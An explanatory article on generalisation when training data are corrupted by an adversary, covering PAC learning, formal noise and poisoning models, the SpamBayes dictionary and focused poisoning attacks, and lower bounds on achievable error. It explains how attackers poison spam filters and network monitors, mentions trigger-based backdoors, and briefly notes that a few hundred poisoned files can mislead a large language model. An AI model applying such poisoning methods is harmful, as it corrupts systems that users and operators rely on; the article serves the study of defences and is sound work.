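# Generalisation in Machine Learning When Training Data Are Corrupted by an Adversary

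## Generalisation and the secure learner

In machine learning, generalisation means accurate prediction on new data from the distribution of interest, not only on the training examples. The classical theory, developed from work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970, assumes that those examples are a fair sample of that distribution. Data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to make the trained model err, violates that assumption for some of the examples. Computer security researchers took up the problem in the 2000s, when spam filters and intrusion detectors began to learn from data that spammers and intruders could partly write.

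### Learning from a sample

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, compare two ways to build a spam filter. One filter stores every email that users have marked as spam and discards any new email that exactly matches a stored one. The other extracts words that tend to occur in spam and checks new mail for them. Only the word filter can flag a spam email that nobody has seen before, but it can also flag a legitimate email that contains a suspicious word.

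In the theory's terms, an example is a pair (x, y), where x is an email and y its label: 1 for spam, 0 for legitimate mail. The sample, or training set, holds n examples. A hypothesis h is a rule that assigns a label to every possible email. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules from which the learner may choose, for instance every rule that adds up one weight per word and compares the total with a threshold. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each prediction, and the simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With that loss, two quantities describe a hypothesis:

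Risk: R(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a new, uncorrupted example

Training error: T(h) = the share of the n training examples on which h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

The generalisation gap is R(h) − T(h). A learner can compute the training error of any hypothesis but not its risk, because the distribution that produces future email is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) uses training error as a stand-in for risk and picks the hypothesis in H with the lowest training error.

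ERM can fail badly when H is too rich. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the extreme case of a lookup table, which returns the stored label for each training email and a default, say "legitimate", for any other email. Its training error is zero, but if half of all email is spam and new messages rarely repeat old ones word for word, its risk is about one half, the same as a coin toss. Fitting the sample at the expense of new data is called overfitting. Underfitting occurs when H is so poor that even its best member has high risk, as when a filter may look at only one word. The risk of the hypothesis ERM picks is the lowest risk available in H plus the excess error, which is the difference between the two. Enlarging H lowers the lowest available risk but tends to raise the excess error.

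Regularisation handles this trade-off by adding a penalty for complexity. In the form that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, use, the learner chooses the h in H that minimises

Σ ℓ(yᵢ, h(xᵢ)) + λρ(h)

where the sum runs over the training examples, ρ(h) measures the complexity of h (the sum of its squared weights, for example) and λ sets the exchange rate between complexity and fit. With λ = 0 the rule is plain ERM. With a very large λ the learner returns the simplest hypothesis whatever the data.

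The penalty ρ scores single hypotheses. The standard measure for a whole class is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "spam if the email has more than a exclamation marks" have d = 1. We can give a single email either label by changing a, but if one email has three exclamation marks and another has seven, no value of a marks the first as spam and the second as legitimate. Intervals on a line have d = 2, and rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have d = 4. The class of all lookup tables has infinite VC dimension because it can label any number of points in every possible way. Counting adjustable parameters is an unreliable substitute, because a family of sine waves with a single adjustable frequency also has infinite VC dimension.

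A class is learnable in this sense exactly when d is finite, and ERM then learns it whatever the distribution. Up to constant factors, d also determines how much data learning takes. In the realisable setting, where some hypothesis in H makes no errors on clean data, about (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to bring the risk below ε with probability 1 − δ. In the agnostic setting, where no hypothesis need be perfect and the learner's risk is compared with that of the best one in H, reaching an excess error of ε takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

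### The assumption behind the guarantee

These guarantees assume that the training examples and the future examples are independent draws from the same distribution. A short proof for the simplest case shows where this assumption is used. Let H be finite and contain a perfect hypothesis, and call a hypothesis bad if its risk exceeds ε. Because training and future examples share a distribution, a bad hypothesis labels a random training example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. The examples are also independent, so it labels all n correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them labels the whole sample correctly is at most |H|e^(−εn). This bound falls to δ once n reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For a class of a million hypotheses, with ε and δ both at 1 per cent, about 1,840 examples are enough.

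Independence lets us multiply the probabilities that a bad hypothesis looks right on each of the n training emails. Identical distribution makes those probabilities equal and ties them to the risk, since a training email is as likely to expose a bad hypothesis as a future email would be. Suppose an attacker writes one training email in a hundred. The attacker can choose those emails so that a bad hypothesis is certain to look right on them and the perfect hypothesis looks wrong. ERM still finds the lowest training error, but that error is measured on a mixture of genuine and planted mail that the filter will not meet in use. An attacker can also leave the training data alone and change the later mail, as spammers do when they misspell telltale words.

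Barreno and colleagues call the identical-distribution half of the assumption stationarity, and in 2010 they described learning without it as "the crux of the secure learning problem". Real data drift even when nobody is attacking, so engineers retrain their models at intervals. Retraining also gives an attacker regular opportunities to corrupt the training set, and Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a gradual attack of this kind may be difficult to detect.

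### Secure learning as a game

The 2010 paper models the contest as a game between a defender and an attacker. When the attacker can reach the training data, Barreno and colleagues order the moves as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure, for example regularised ERM with a given class, loss and λ.
2. The attacker chooses one method for corrupting the training data and another for producing the evaluation data.
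3. The procedure turns the corrupted sample into a hypothesis.
4. The attacker's second method, which may depend on that hypothesis, produces the evaluation data.
5. The defender pays the total cost of the hypothesis's errors on those data.

The defender chooses a learning procedure first, and the attacker knows what it is. This assumption follows the practice in computer security of overestimating the opponent. The limits on the attacker depend on the application. The most important is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If the attacker controls all of it, it is hard to see how a learner could learn anything useful. The attacker may also lack control over the labels if people label the training set by hand.

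Barreno and colleagues discuss an earlier spam defence, by Dalvi and others, in which the defender moves last and adjusts the filter to counter the attacker's best response to the original. If the attacker then alters nothing, the adjusted filter misclassifies some messages that the original classified correctly. Barreno and colleagues expect that changes that protect a learner in the worst case will generally make it less accurate on average. Regularisation, which they had proposed as a defence in 2006, has the same drawback. A stronger penalty reduces the influence of the attacker's examples, but also that of the legitimate ones. They labelled that proposal speculative and left its practical effect to later research.

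The attacks differ along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit errors that the trained model already makes. The second, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs past the filter (false negatives), from availability attacks, which deny service, usually by making the filter block harmless inputs (false positives). The third, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks on a particular input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs. Influence determines which moves the attacker can make in the game, while the other two axes determine which errors harm the defender.

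| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam email | Mis-train the filter to block one particular legitimate email |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train the filter to pass any one of many variants of a spam email | Mis-train the filter to block much of the normal mail |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam email | Forge a victim's address on spam, so that bounces and complaints flood that inbox |
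| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam email will get through | Flood any of several inboxes in the same way |

In a simple causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that considers only which words occur cannot tell the two emails apart. If it trains on the harmless email as legitimate mail, it gives the later advertisement the same good score. The spammer must get the first message into a training round before the campaign starts, and words that strongly indicate spam are harder to make look legitimate in this way.

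*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a slower attack of the same type on a network monitor. The monitor learned the normal pattern of traffic from past measurements and raised an alarm at unusual surges, such as those of a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a service with requests. The attacker added junk traffic along the route of the planned attack, so that the monitor learned to treat large swings there as normal. When the junk traffic grew by 5 or 15 per cent a week, the monitor missed a significantly larger share of attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1 or 2 per cent a week took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

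The same paper added privacy violations to the security violation axis. In these, an attacker uses a model's responses to infer confidential information. Schemes derived from this one are still in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage in the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Some terms have broadened in meaning. In a presentation on adversarial machine learning at the institute, Vassilev defines an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, which would cover blocking a legitimate email as well as missing spam.

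### The attack on SpamBayes

The best-known early demonstration of a causative attack is *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), in which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker could write the body of an email but had little control over its headers, and every attack email was labelled "spam" in the training set. These labels were correct, so the attack relied only on the emails' unusual choice of words.

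SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 and 1. Before smoothing, the score is

s(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w)

A smoothing step pulls the scores of rare words towards a prior value, which makes the procedure a case of regularised ERM with λ = 1. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in a message into a single score. By default, it labels the message legitimate if this score is at most 0.15, "unsure" if it is above 0.15 but at most 0.9, and spam if it is higher.

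In the dictionary attack, each attack email contains a huge list of words likely to occur in legitimate mail. A few such emails can have a large effect. Suppose a training set holds 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, and a word occurs in ten of the legitimate emails and in no spam. Its unsmoothed score is 0. If the attacker adds 101 emails that contain the word, it then occurs in about 2 per cent of spam and 0.2 per cent of legitimate mail, and its score rises to about 0.91. The same emails also raise the score of every other uncommon word on the list.

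Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the Enron company's email. They compared three word lists: an idealised list of every possible word, the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, and an English dictionary of 98,568 words. With 101 attack emails, 1 per cent of the training set, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The idealised list quickly caused it to misclassify all legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage than the Usenet list because it lacks the slang and misspellings of real correspondence, but Barreno and colleagues judged that even its 10 per cent false positive rate made the filter unusable.

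Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 1 per cent needs careful interpretation, because the attack emails are very long. In the Usenet attack, 204 emails made up 2 per cent of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. SpamBayes fits each word's score separately, so an email with 90,000 words affects 90,000 scores. If a learner counted only how many whole messages each hypothesis gets wrong, 101 attack emails could add at most 101 to any count. The result therefore shows how fragile one popular learning rule was, but not how much accuracy learners in general lose for a given amount of corrupted data.

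A second, focused attack in the same paper targeted a single email. A company bidding for a contract might want a rival's bid to go to the customer's spam folder. The attacker guesses some of the words in that message, such as the names of the rival's products and staff, and sends spam that contains them. The tests used an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 randomly chosen target emails. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30 per cent of the target's words correctly, the filter changed its label for 60 per cent of the targets. Partial knowledge was enough because the attack raised the scores of the guessed words much more than it lowered those of the other words. The paper's RONI defence, which rejects training emails that lower accuracy on known mail, caught every dictionary email but could not tell the focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because they affected a message that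 had not yet arrived.

SpamBayes is a simple word counter from an earlier period. Its numbers do not carry over to present systems, but the same concern applies to them. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots.

### Three goals for a secure learner

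A defender may want low average error, meaning that the learned hypothesis still has low risk on new, uncorrupted examples after an adversary has corrupted a fraction η of the training examples. This is ordinary generalisation from a worse sample. The dictionary attack aims to raise this average error.

Low risk does not guarantee a correct answer on a chosen input. If the rival's bid is one of 10,000 emails that the customer will receive, misclassifying it raises the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. No measurement of average accuracy would register the change, but that email may be the only one that matters to the sender. An adversary who knows the test point can use every corrupted example to cause an error there, so instance-targeted poisoning needs its own definitions and guarantees.

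Another goal is to classify altered inputs correctly. The training data may be clean, but the adversary modifies an email before the filter classifies it. Adversarial risk is the probability that some change of size at most r to a test input makes the prediction wrong. It equals ordinary risk at r = 0 and never decreases as r grows, so a filter with excellent average accuracy may still fail on almost any spam whose author swaps a few letters. Some attackers alter both the training data and the test inputs. They poison the training data so that a particular trigger, added later to an input of their choice, produces the answer they want, while the model behaves normally on all other inputs.

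## What an attacker may do to the training data

The attackers in the SpamBayes study could write the body of an email but could not choose its label. Other attackers have more or less freedom, so a theorem about learning from corrupted data needs an exact definition of what the attacker can do. The usual models start with a clean sample of n inputs, drawn independently from a distribution D and labelled by a target rule c from a known class. The models differ in what the adversary sees, what it may change and whether it chooses which examples to corrupt.

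The standard for success is still a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984 as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes its variants. A distribution-free learner must meet the standard for every distribution D, while a fixed-distribution learner must meet it for only one, such as the uniform distribution over bit strings. In Valiant's framework, a learner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input and 1/ε.

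### Models that corrupt only labels

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced random classification noise in 1988. Each label flips independently with the same probability η, which must be below one half. Nobody chooses which labels flip, so this models careless labelling more than an attack. Some emails are harder to label than others, so a variant called Massart noise lets the flip probability differ between inputs. It must still stay below a fixed bound under one half.

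Under malicious classification noise, a coin with probability η of heads is still tossed for each example, but on heads an adversary decides whether to flip the label. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that the name is a little paradoxical, because the learner generally faces fewer wrong labels than under random noise at the same rate.

In agnostic noise, the adversary chooses where the labels are wrong before the sample is drawn. It fixes a labelling rule f that disagrees with c on at most a share η of the distribution, and the learner receives independent examples labelled by f. The rule may be partly random. This would be the ordinary agnostic setting if we measured the learner's error against f, but when an attacker chooses the labels, we care about the error against c.

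Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz defined nasty classification noise in 2002. The adversary reads the whole clean sample, then picks about ηn examples whose labels it may change. A learner that can handle this can also handle agnostic noise at the same rate. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) cites a recent partial converse, in which a learner for agnostic noise can be turned into one for nasty classification noise that needs polynomially more data and has a slightly higher chance of failure. Reading the sample first therefore gives the adversary little advantage over planning ahead.

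### Models that corrupt whole examples

In the malicious noise model, which Valiant defined in 1985, the learner receives examples one at a time. Independently for each example, with probability η, an adversary supplies any input with any label instead of a clean example. Its choice can depend on earlier examples, but it does not know the later ones. In a stronger version, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and which examples have been randomly selected for replacement before it chooses any replacements.

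Huber contamination, introduced in 1964, is a weaker model than malicious noise. The adversary commits in advance to one distribution of outliers, and each training example comes from that distribution with probability η and from the clean one otherwise. A malicious adversary can imitate this by drawing from the outlier distribution whenever it gets to choose an example, so any learner that withstands malicious noise also withstands Huber contamination.

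Nasty noise, also from Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, lets the adversary read the clean sample and choose which examples to corrupt, instead of leaving that choice to chance. The adversary can replace the chosen examples with anything. The number of corrupted examples must follow a binomial distribution with parameters n and η, which keeps the rate comparable with malicious noise. A fixed-rate version allows exactly ηn replacements, rounded down. Diochnos reserves the word "noise" for models in which chance picks the examples, and so classes nasty noise as poisoning.

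### Additions with correct labels

An adversary can also be limited to adding correctly labelled examples. In this setting, called clean-label addition, it reads the n clean examples and inserts m more. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026) specifies that the adversary may repeat inputs and use inputs that D would never produce, and that the learner receives the whole collection in random order.

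An adversary can harm some learners by inserting only correct examples. ERM keeps its guarantee when some hypothesis in the class is perfect. In the previous section's proof for a finite class, the n clean examples rule out every bad hypothesis with high probability. Extra correct examples cannot bring one back, because any hypothesis that fits the enlarged sample also fits the original one. Other learners need less data than the general guarantee for ERM requires, but they rely on the examples being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. Inserted examples can break exchangeability. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) shows that such an adversary can raise the error of every known optimal learner for binary classification above the optimal level. Learners whose guarantees rest on uniform convergence, meaning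 that training error is close to risk for every hypothesis at once, keep those guarantees.

The adversary has to see the sample to achieve this. If it must choose its additions without seeing the sample, a learner can still reach the best error rate for clean data, which is of order d/n.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes also added correctly labelled messages, but it did far more damage. SpamBayes does not look for a rule that fits every message, so the argument about ERM does not apply to it. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who add correctly labelled examples to target specific test points rather than to raise average error. The attacker in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) only removes examples, so every label that reaches the learner is still correct.

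| Model | What the adversary sees | What it may change | What decides which examples are corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | No adversary | Labels flip automatically | Coin tosses |
| Malicious classification noise | The examples so far | Labels | Coin tosses |
| Agnostic noise | Not the sample | Labels, by a rule fixed in advance | The adversary, before the draw |
| Nasty classification noise | The whole clean sample | Labels | The adversary |
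| Huber contamination | Not the sample | Whole examples, from one fixed distribution | Coin tosses |
| Malicious noise | The examples so far | Whole examples | Coin tosses |
| Strong malicious noise | The whole clean sample and the tosses | Whole examples | Coin tosses |
| Nasty noise | The whole clean sample | Whole examples | The adversary |
| Clean-label addition | The whole clean sample | Nothing; it adds m correct examples | No example is corrupted |

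### One dataset under three kinds of noise

Consider a spam filter that looks only at who sent an email. Ten senders, A to J, each send a tenth of all mail, and each sends either only spam or only legitimate messages. The training set holds five emails from each sender, and ERM gives each sender the most common label among its training emails. With η at 12 per cent, about six of the fifty emails are corrupted. Suppose that under random and malicious noise the coin flips select one email from each of A to F.

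| | Sender A, right and wrong labels | Sender B, right and wrong labels | Other senders | Risk after ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 | No wrong labels | 0 |
| Random noise | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | One wrong label each for C to F | 0 |
| Malicious noise | 4 and 5 | 4 and 1 | No wrong labels | 10% |
| Nasty noise | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | No wrong labels | 20% |

Random flips leave every sender with a correct majority. The malicious adversary can replace the same six genuine emails with anything. It forges five emails from A, which outvote A's four remaining genuine ones, and has one forgery left, too few to overturn another sender. The nasty adversary chooses which emails to corrupt. Each label it changes removes a correct vote and adds a wrong one, so changing three of A's five labels is enough to overturn A, and three more changes are enough for B.

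The nasty adversary changed only labels in this example, so nasty classification noise does the same damage. Malicious classification noise does no damage, because the adversary can flip at most one label for each of six senders. Foresight would not have helped the malicious adversary, since the coin flips would still have selected the same six emails. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that malicious noise and its strong version are equivalent in this sense if the learner may use a polynomially larger sample.

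Diochnos gives a more general version of the nasty attack. Each hypothesis classifies a string of bits only by how many 1s it contains, so ERM again takes a majority vote within each group of strings that have the same number of 1s. An adversary that may choose which labels to flip needs a budget only slightly above ε/2 to force a risk of at least ε. It picks groups that together make up a little more than ε of the distribution and flips just over half of the labels in each.

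### Why random noise averages out

A short calculation explains why ERM survives random flips. Suppose that a hypothesis h has risk R(h). It disagrees with a noisy example in two cases: the label is correct and h is wrong, or the label has flipped and h is right. The probability of disagreement is therefore

(1 − η)R(h) + η(1 − R(h)) = η + (1 − 2η)R(h)

When η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so a hypothesis with lower risk also has lower expected disagreement with the noisy data. The noise adds the same constant to every hypothesis's expected disagreement and shrinks the gaps between hypotheses. In the example above, the perfect filter disagrees with 12 per cent of noisy emails on average, and a filter that gets one sender wrong disagrees with 19.6 per cent.

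The learner then needs enough data to see the smaller gaps. Diochnos proves, following Angluin and Laird, that for a finite class H containing the target, ERM succeeds once

n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

For a million hypotheses, with ε and δ at 1 per cent, this comes to about 660,000 examples at η = 12 per cent and about 38 million at η = 45 per cent. These figures are upper bounds on the number needed, and Laird has proved a tighter bound. The learner does not need to know η exactly, only an upper bound on it that is below one half. It can estimate such a bound from the data, because the best hypothesis in the class disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of exactly η.

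The number of examples that is enough for random label flips is also enough for malicious classification noise. Malicious noise is equivalent to flipping labels at random and then letting the adversary undo some of the flips. Each label the adversary restores reduces the target's disagreements with the sample by one, and those of any bad hypothesis by at most one. The target's lead over the bad hypotheses therefore cannot shrink.

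Empirical risk minimisation can take too long to compute. For example, a rule may be a conjunction, such as "spam if the email contains both *free* and *winner*". Finding the conjunction with the fewest disagreements on an arbitrary sample is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. On clean data, an easier method starts with every word in the rule and deletes any word that is missing from a spam email. But a single email wrongly labelled as spam can make this method delete a word that belongs in the rule. The remedy is to base each deletion on frequencies in a large sample instead of on one email.

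Many efficient learners can be rewritten in this way to use only averages over the data, which they can estimate reliably despite random noise. The notable exception is learners for parity functions, whose output depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Efficient learners for parities exist on clean data, but researchers widely believe that none exists under random classification noise, and several cryptographic schemes depend on that assumption.

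Averaging works against random flips because the correct label is more likely than the wrong one at every input. An adversary can concentrate its corruptions on a few inputs until the correct label is in the minority there. More data do not prevent this, since the number of corrupted examples grows in proportion. If the ten senders supply 500 training emails instead of 50, the chance that random flips overturn or tie the vote for a given sender falls below one in a million. But the malicious adversary now has about 60 forgeries, which outnumber A's 44 or so genuine emails, so it still wins the vote for A. The nasty adversary needs 26 corruptions each for A and B, and has enough for both. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that under malicious noise no learner can guarantee an error much below η, however much data it has.

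### Whether nasty noise is harder than malicious noise

In the example the nasty adversary did twice as much damage. A learner with unlimited computing time can keep its error to at most a constant multiple of η in both models by running ERM, so any larger difference between the models must concern efficient learners. There was some evidence of such a difference, because Servedio had shown how to turn weak learners, which do only slightly better than guessing, into accurate ones under malicious noise, and nobody had done the same for nasty noise.

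Blanc and colleagues show that for distribution-free learners the two models are essentially equivalent. If an efficient learner reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η, then another efficient learner reaches error

1.01 × (ε(1 − η) + η)

under nasty noise at the same rate. The factor 1.01 can be any constant above 1. With η at 2 per cent and ε at 3 per cent, for instance, the new error is about 5 per cent. Blanc later proved that, apart from that factor, the increase cannot be avoided in general. The equivalence carries Servedio's method over to nasty noise.

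The nasty adversary can remove genuine examples of its choice, and it sees the whole sample before it acts. The proof deals with these two advantages separately.

The first case is removal by an adversary that must act in advance, by altering the distribution from which the examples come. It replaces a share η of the probability with something else. The rest of the clean distribution D, rescaled, is itself a clean distribution D′ with correct labels, so the altered distribution is a Huber contamination of D′. In the email example, deleting most of A's messages leaves data that look as if A seldom writes. A distribution-free learner must handle D′ as well as D, so it reaches error ε on D′. Since D′ accounts for a share 1 − η of D, the error on D is at most ε(1 − η) + η, even if the hypothesis is wrong on everything the adversary removed.

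The new learner deals with the second advantage by collecting a much larger sample and training on a random subset, which it picks only after the adversary has corrupted the large sample. A theorem by Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant shows that, with a large enough sample, an adversary who reads the data does hardly better than one who altered the distribution in advance. The required sample size grows roughly as the fourth power of the original, so the result shows that such a learner exists but does not make it practical.

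The argument about removal fails for a learner that works on only one distribution, because its guarantee does not cover D′. Blanc and colleagues assume that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as does most of cryptography. For any constant r, they construct a class and a rate η such that, on uniformly distributed inputs, an efficient learner reaches high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient learner reaches even 51 per cent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

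The construction divides the input space into two parts. The labels in the first part give a codeword, a string of bits from an error-correcting code, with each bit repeated across many inputs. The labels in the second part come from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses without the key. The key depends on the codeword and on a short seed. A learner can find the seed by trying every value, but it must recover the codeword from the first part to predict the labels in the second.

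Every codeword contains few 1s, so the nasty adversary can change them all to 0 by corrupting only a small fraction of the examples. The learner then sees a string of 0s whatever the secret was. The malicious adversary can only add examples with the opposite label, not remove genuine ones, so both labels appear many times for any bit it attacks. The learner knows the distribution, so it knows roughly how many genuine examples of each bit to expect, and it marks a bit as unknown when both labels reach that number. If the adversary attacks exactly the 1s, the unknown bits show where the 1s were. Even when many bits are unknown, the code lets the learner narrow the codeword down to a short list of candidates, which it then tests on the second part of the data.

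### Learners that ignore contradictory examples

The malicious adversary fails in this construction because it leaves contradictions in the data. Clean data never contain the same input with two different labels, since the target rule gives each input one label. If a learner finds both labels on one input, it knows that the adversary attacked that input and planted at least one of the labels. A nasty adversary can avoid such contradictions by changing every copy of an input. In the email example, it could use five of its six corruptions to relabel all of A's messages, and the sample would still look consistent.

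Many learners make no use of contradictory examples, which are pairs of examples with the same input and opposite labels. Blanc and colleagues define learners that ignore contradictory examples (ICE learners) as those that delete such pairs until none are left and then train on the rest. Some common algorithms ignore these pairs automatically. If the labels are +1 and −1 and an algorithm uses only averages of g(x) × y, for functions g of its choice, the two members of a contradictory pair cancel out.

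For ICE learners, the noise rates that can be tolerated under the two models differ by at most a factor of two, even on a fixed distribution. If an efficient ICE learner withstands malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient learner with nearly the same error withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The proof shows that a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using twice as many corruptions. If the nasty adversary removes k genuine examples and inserts k false ones, the malicious adversary uses k corruptions to contradict the same genuine examples, so that the ICE learner deletes them, and another k to insert the same false ones. After the deletions, the learner trains on the same data in both cases, so a learner that withstands the malicious attack also withstands the nasty one.

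The factor of two is the best possible, again if one-way functions exist. For any κ above one half, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that an ICE learner can learn under malicious noise at rate η, with error of order η, but that no efficient learner can learn to 51 per cent accuracy under nasty noise at rate κη. The malicious adversary needs two corruptions to reverse one label for an ICE learner, one to cancel the genuine example and one to put a false example in its place, while the nasty adversary needs only one.

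So in the first construction, where the gap is arbitrarily wide, any ICE learner does worse than a learner that takes contradictions into account. But both constructions are artificial, because their classes are designed to hide a cryptographic key. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether ignoring contradictions ever hurts a learner on a natural class.

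## The error that no amount of data removes

The cryptographic gaps between malicious and nasty noise exist only because the learner's computing time is limited. Even with unlimited time and data, an error of order η remains under both attacks. Its exact size depends on the attack and on whether the learner must give one fixed answer for each input.

### Two targets behind the same data

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li derived this error for malicious noise with a technique they call the method of induced distributions. They choose two possible targets and an attack on each so that the learner receives the same data whichever target is true.

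Suppose two rules, c₁ and c₂, give the same label to every email except those from one sender, A, who sends a share p of all mail. Rule c₁ labels everything from A as spam, and c₂ labels it all as legitimate. Let c₁ be the target rule.

1. A training example is a genuine email from A, with the label "spam", with probability (1 − η)p.
2. Whenever the adversary may choose an example, it supplies an email from A with the label "legitimate". This happens with probability η.
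3. The two labels are equally frequent among A's emails when η = (1 − η)p, which means that p = η/(1 − η).

If c₂ is the target, the adversary instead supplies emails from A labelled "spam". With this value of p, both cases produce the same mixture: a share η of emails from A labelled "spam", a share η of emails from A labelled "legitimate", and a share 1 − 2η of uncorrupted emails from everyone else.

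Since the data have the same distribution in both cases, so does the learner's output. If the learner decides with probability q that A sends spam, it is wrong with probability 1 − q under c₁ and q under c₂, so in at least one case it is wrong with probability at least one half. A deterministic hypothesis that is wrong about A misclassifies all of A's mail, which is a fraction η/(1 − η) of the total, so its risk is at least that large. At η = 10 per cent, this is about 11.1 per cent. A larger sample does not help, because it only brings A's labels closer to an even split.

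Read the other way round, the argument limits the corruption that a learner can withstand. To guarantee a risk below ε, it needs η < ε/(1 + ε). If the adversary has a larger budget than the attack requires, it can toss a coin and supply an honest example some of the time. Kearns and Li's own gloss is that 90 per cent accuracy requires less than about 10 per cent error in the data. The limit applies to every learner that outputs deterministic rules, whatever its running time, and to almost every hypothesis class. The class only has to contain two rules that agree on some inputs and disagree on others. (The original proof uses two disputed inputs instead of one, because its learner requests positive and negative examples separately.)

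Learning also takes more data as η approaches the limit of ε/(1 + ε). *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) showed that a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the distance between η and that limit.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) uses a similar argument to obtain a larger error, 2η. Suppose A sends a share 2η of all mail, and the adversary tosses a fair coin for each of A's training emails to decide whether to flip its label. Each training example then has probability 2η × ½ = η of coming from A and having its label flipped, so the number of corruptions follows the binomial distribution that the model requires. A's training labels look like coin tosses under either target, and a deterministic hypothesis that guesses wrong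 has risk 2η.

This attack changes only labels, and the adversary can plan it before the sample is drawn, so the bound of 2η also holds for nasty classification noise and agnostic noise. The two targets share the same input distribution, so knowing that distribution does not help a deterministic learner in the worst case.

### Empirical risk minimisation reaches the bound

ERM matches the lower bound for nasty noise, apart from a term that vanishes as the sample grows. Assume the target c belongs to a class of VC dimension d, and let k be the number of corrupted examples, which is close to ηn.

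1. The target disagrees with the corrupted sample only where the adversary changed something, so on at most k examples.
2. ERM picks the hypothesis h with the fewest disagreements. Since it could have picked c, h also disagrees with at most k examples.
3. The clean sample differs from the corrupted one in at most k places. So h disagrees with at most 2k examples of the clean sample, a share of about 2η.
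4. The clean sample consists of independent draws, so with probability 1 − δ the risk of every hypothesis in the class is close to its training error on that sample.

Together these steps give

R(h) ≤ 2η + O(√((d + log(1/δ))/n))

The adversary sees the clean sample before it acts, so h may depend on that sample in complicated ways. The proof allows for this because step 4 covers every hypothesis in the class at once, including whichever one the adversary steers the learner towards. The last term also accounts for the random variation of k around ηn.

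Under malicious noise, ERM's hypothesis disagrees with at most k examples in total, so it disagrees with at most k of the n − k genuine ones, or at most a fraction of about η/(1 − η). The genuine examples are still a fair sample of the distribution because coin tosses decided which examples stayed genuine. Under nasty noise the adversary chooses which examples to replace, so the proof has to use the full clean sample, including the examples that the adversary removed.

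Corruption and complexity enter the bound as separate terms. Four times as much data halves the complexity term, and a richer class increases it, but neither affects the corruption term, 2η. At a corruption rate of 1 per cent, the error that more data cannot remove is at most 2 per cent, far less than SpamBayes lost to the dictionary attack at the same rate.

The second term can shrink faster if we accept a slightly larger first term. Blanc uses a bound in which, for any fixed α > 0, risk is at most (1 + α) times the clean training error, plus ε, once n is of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. An error of 2.05η + ε therefore takes about d/ε examples, compared with about d/ε² for 2η + ε.

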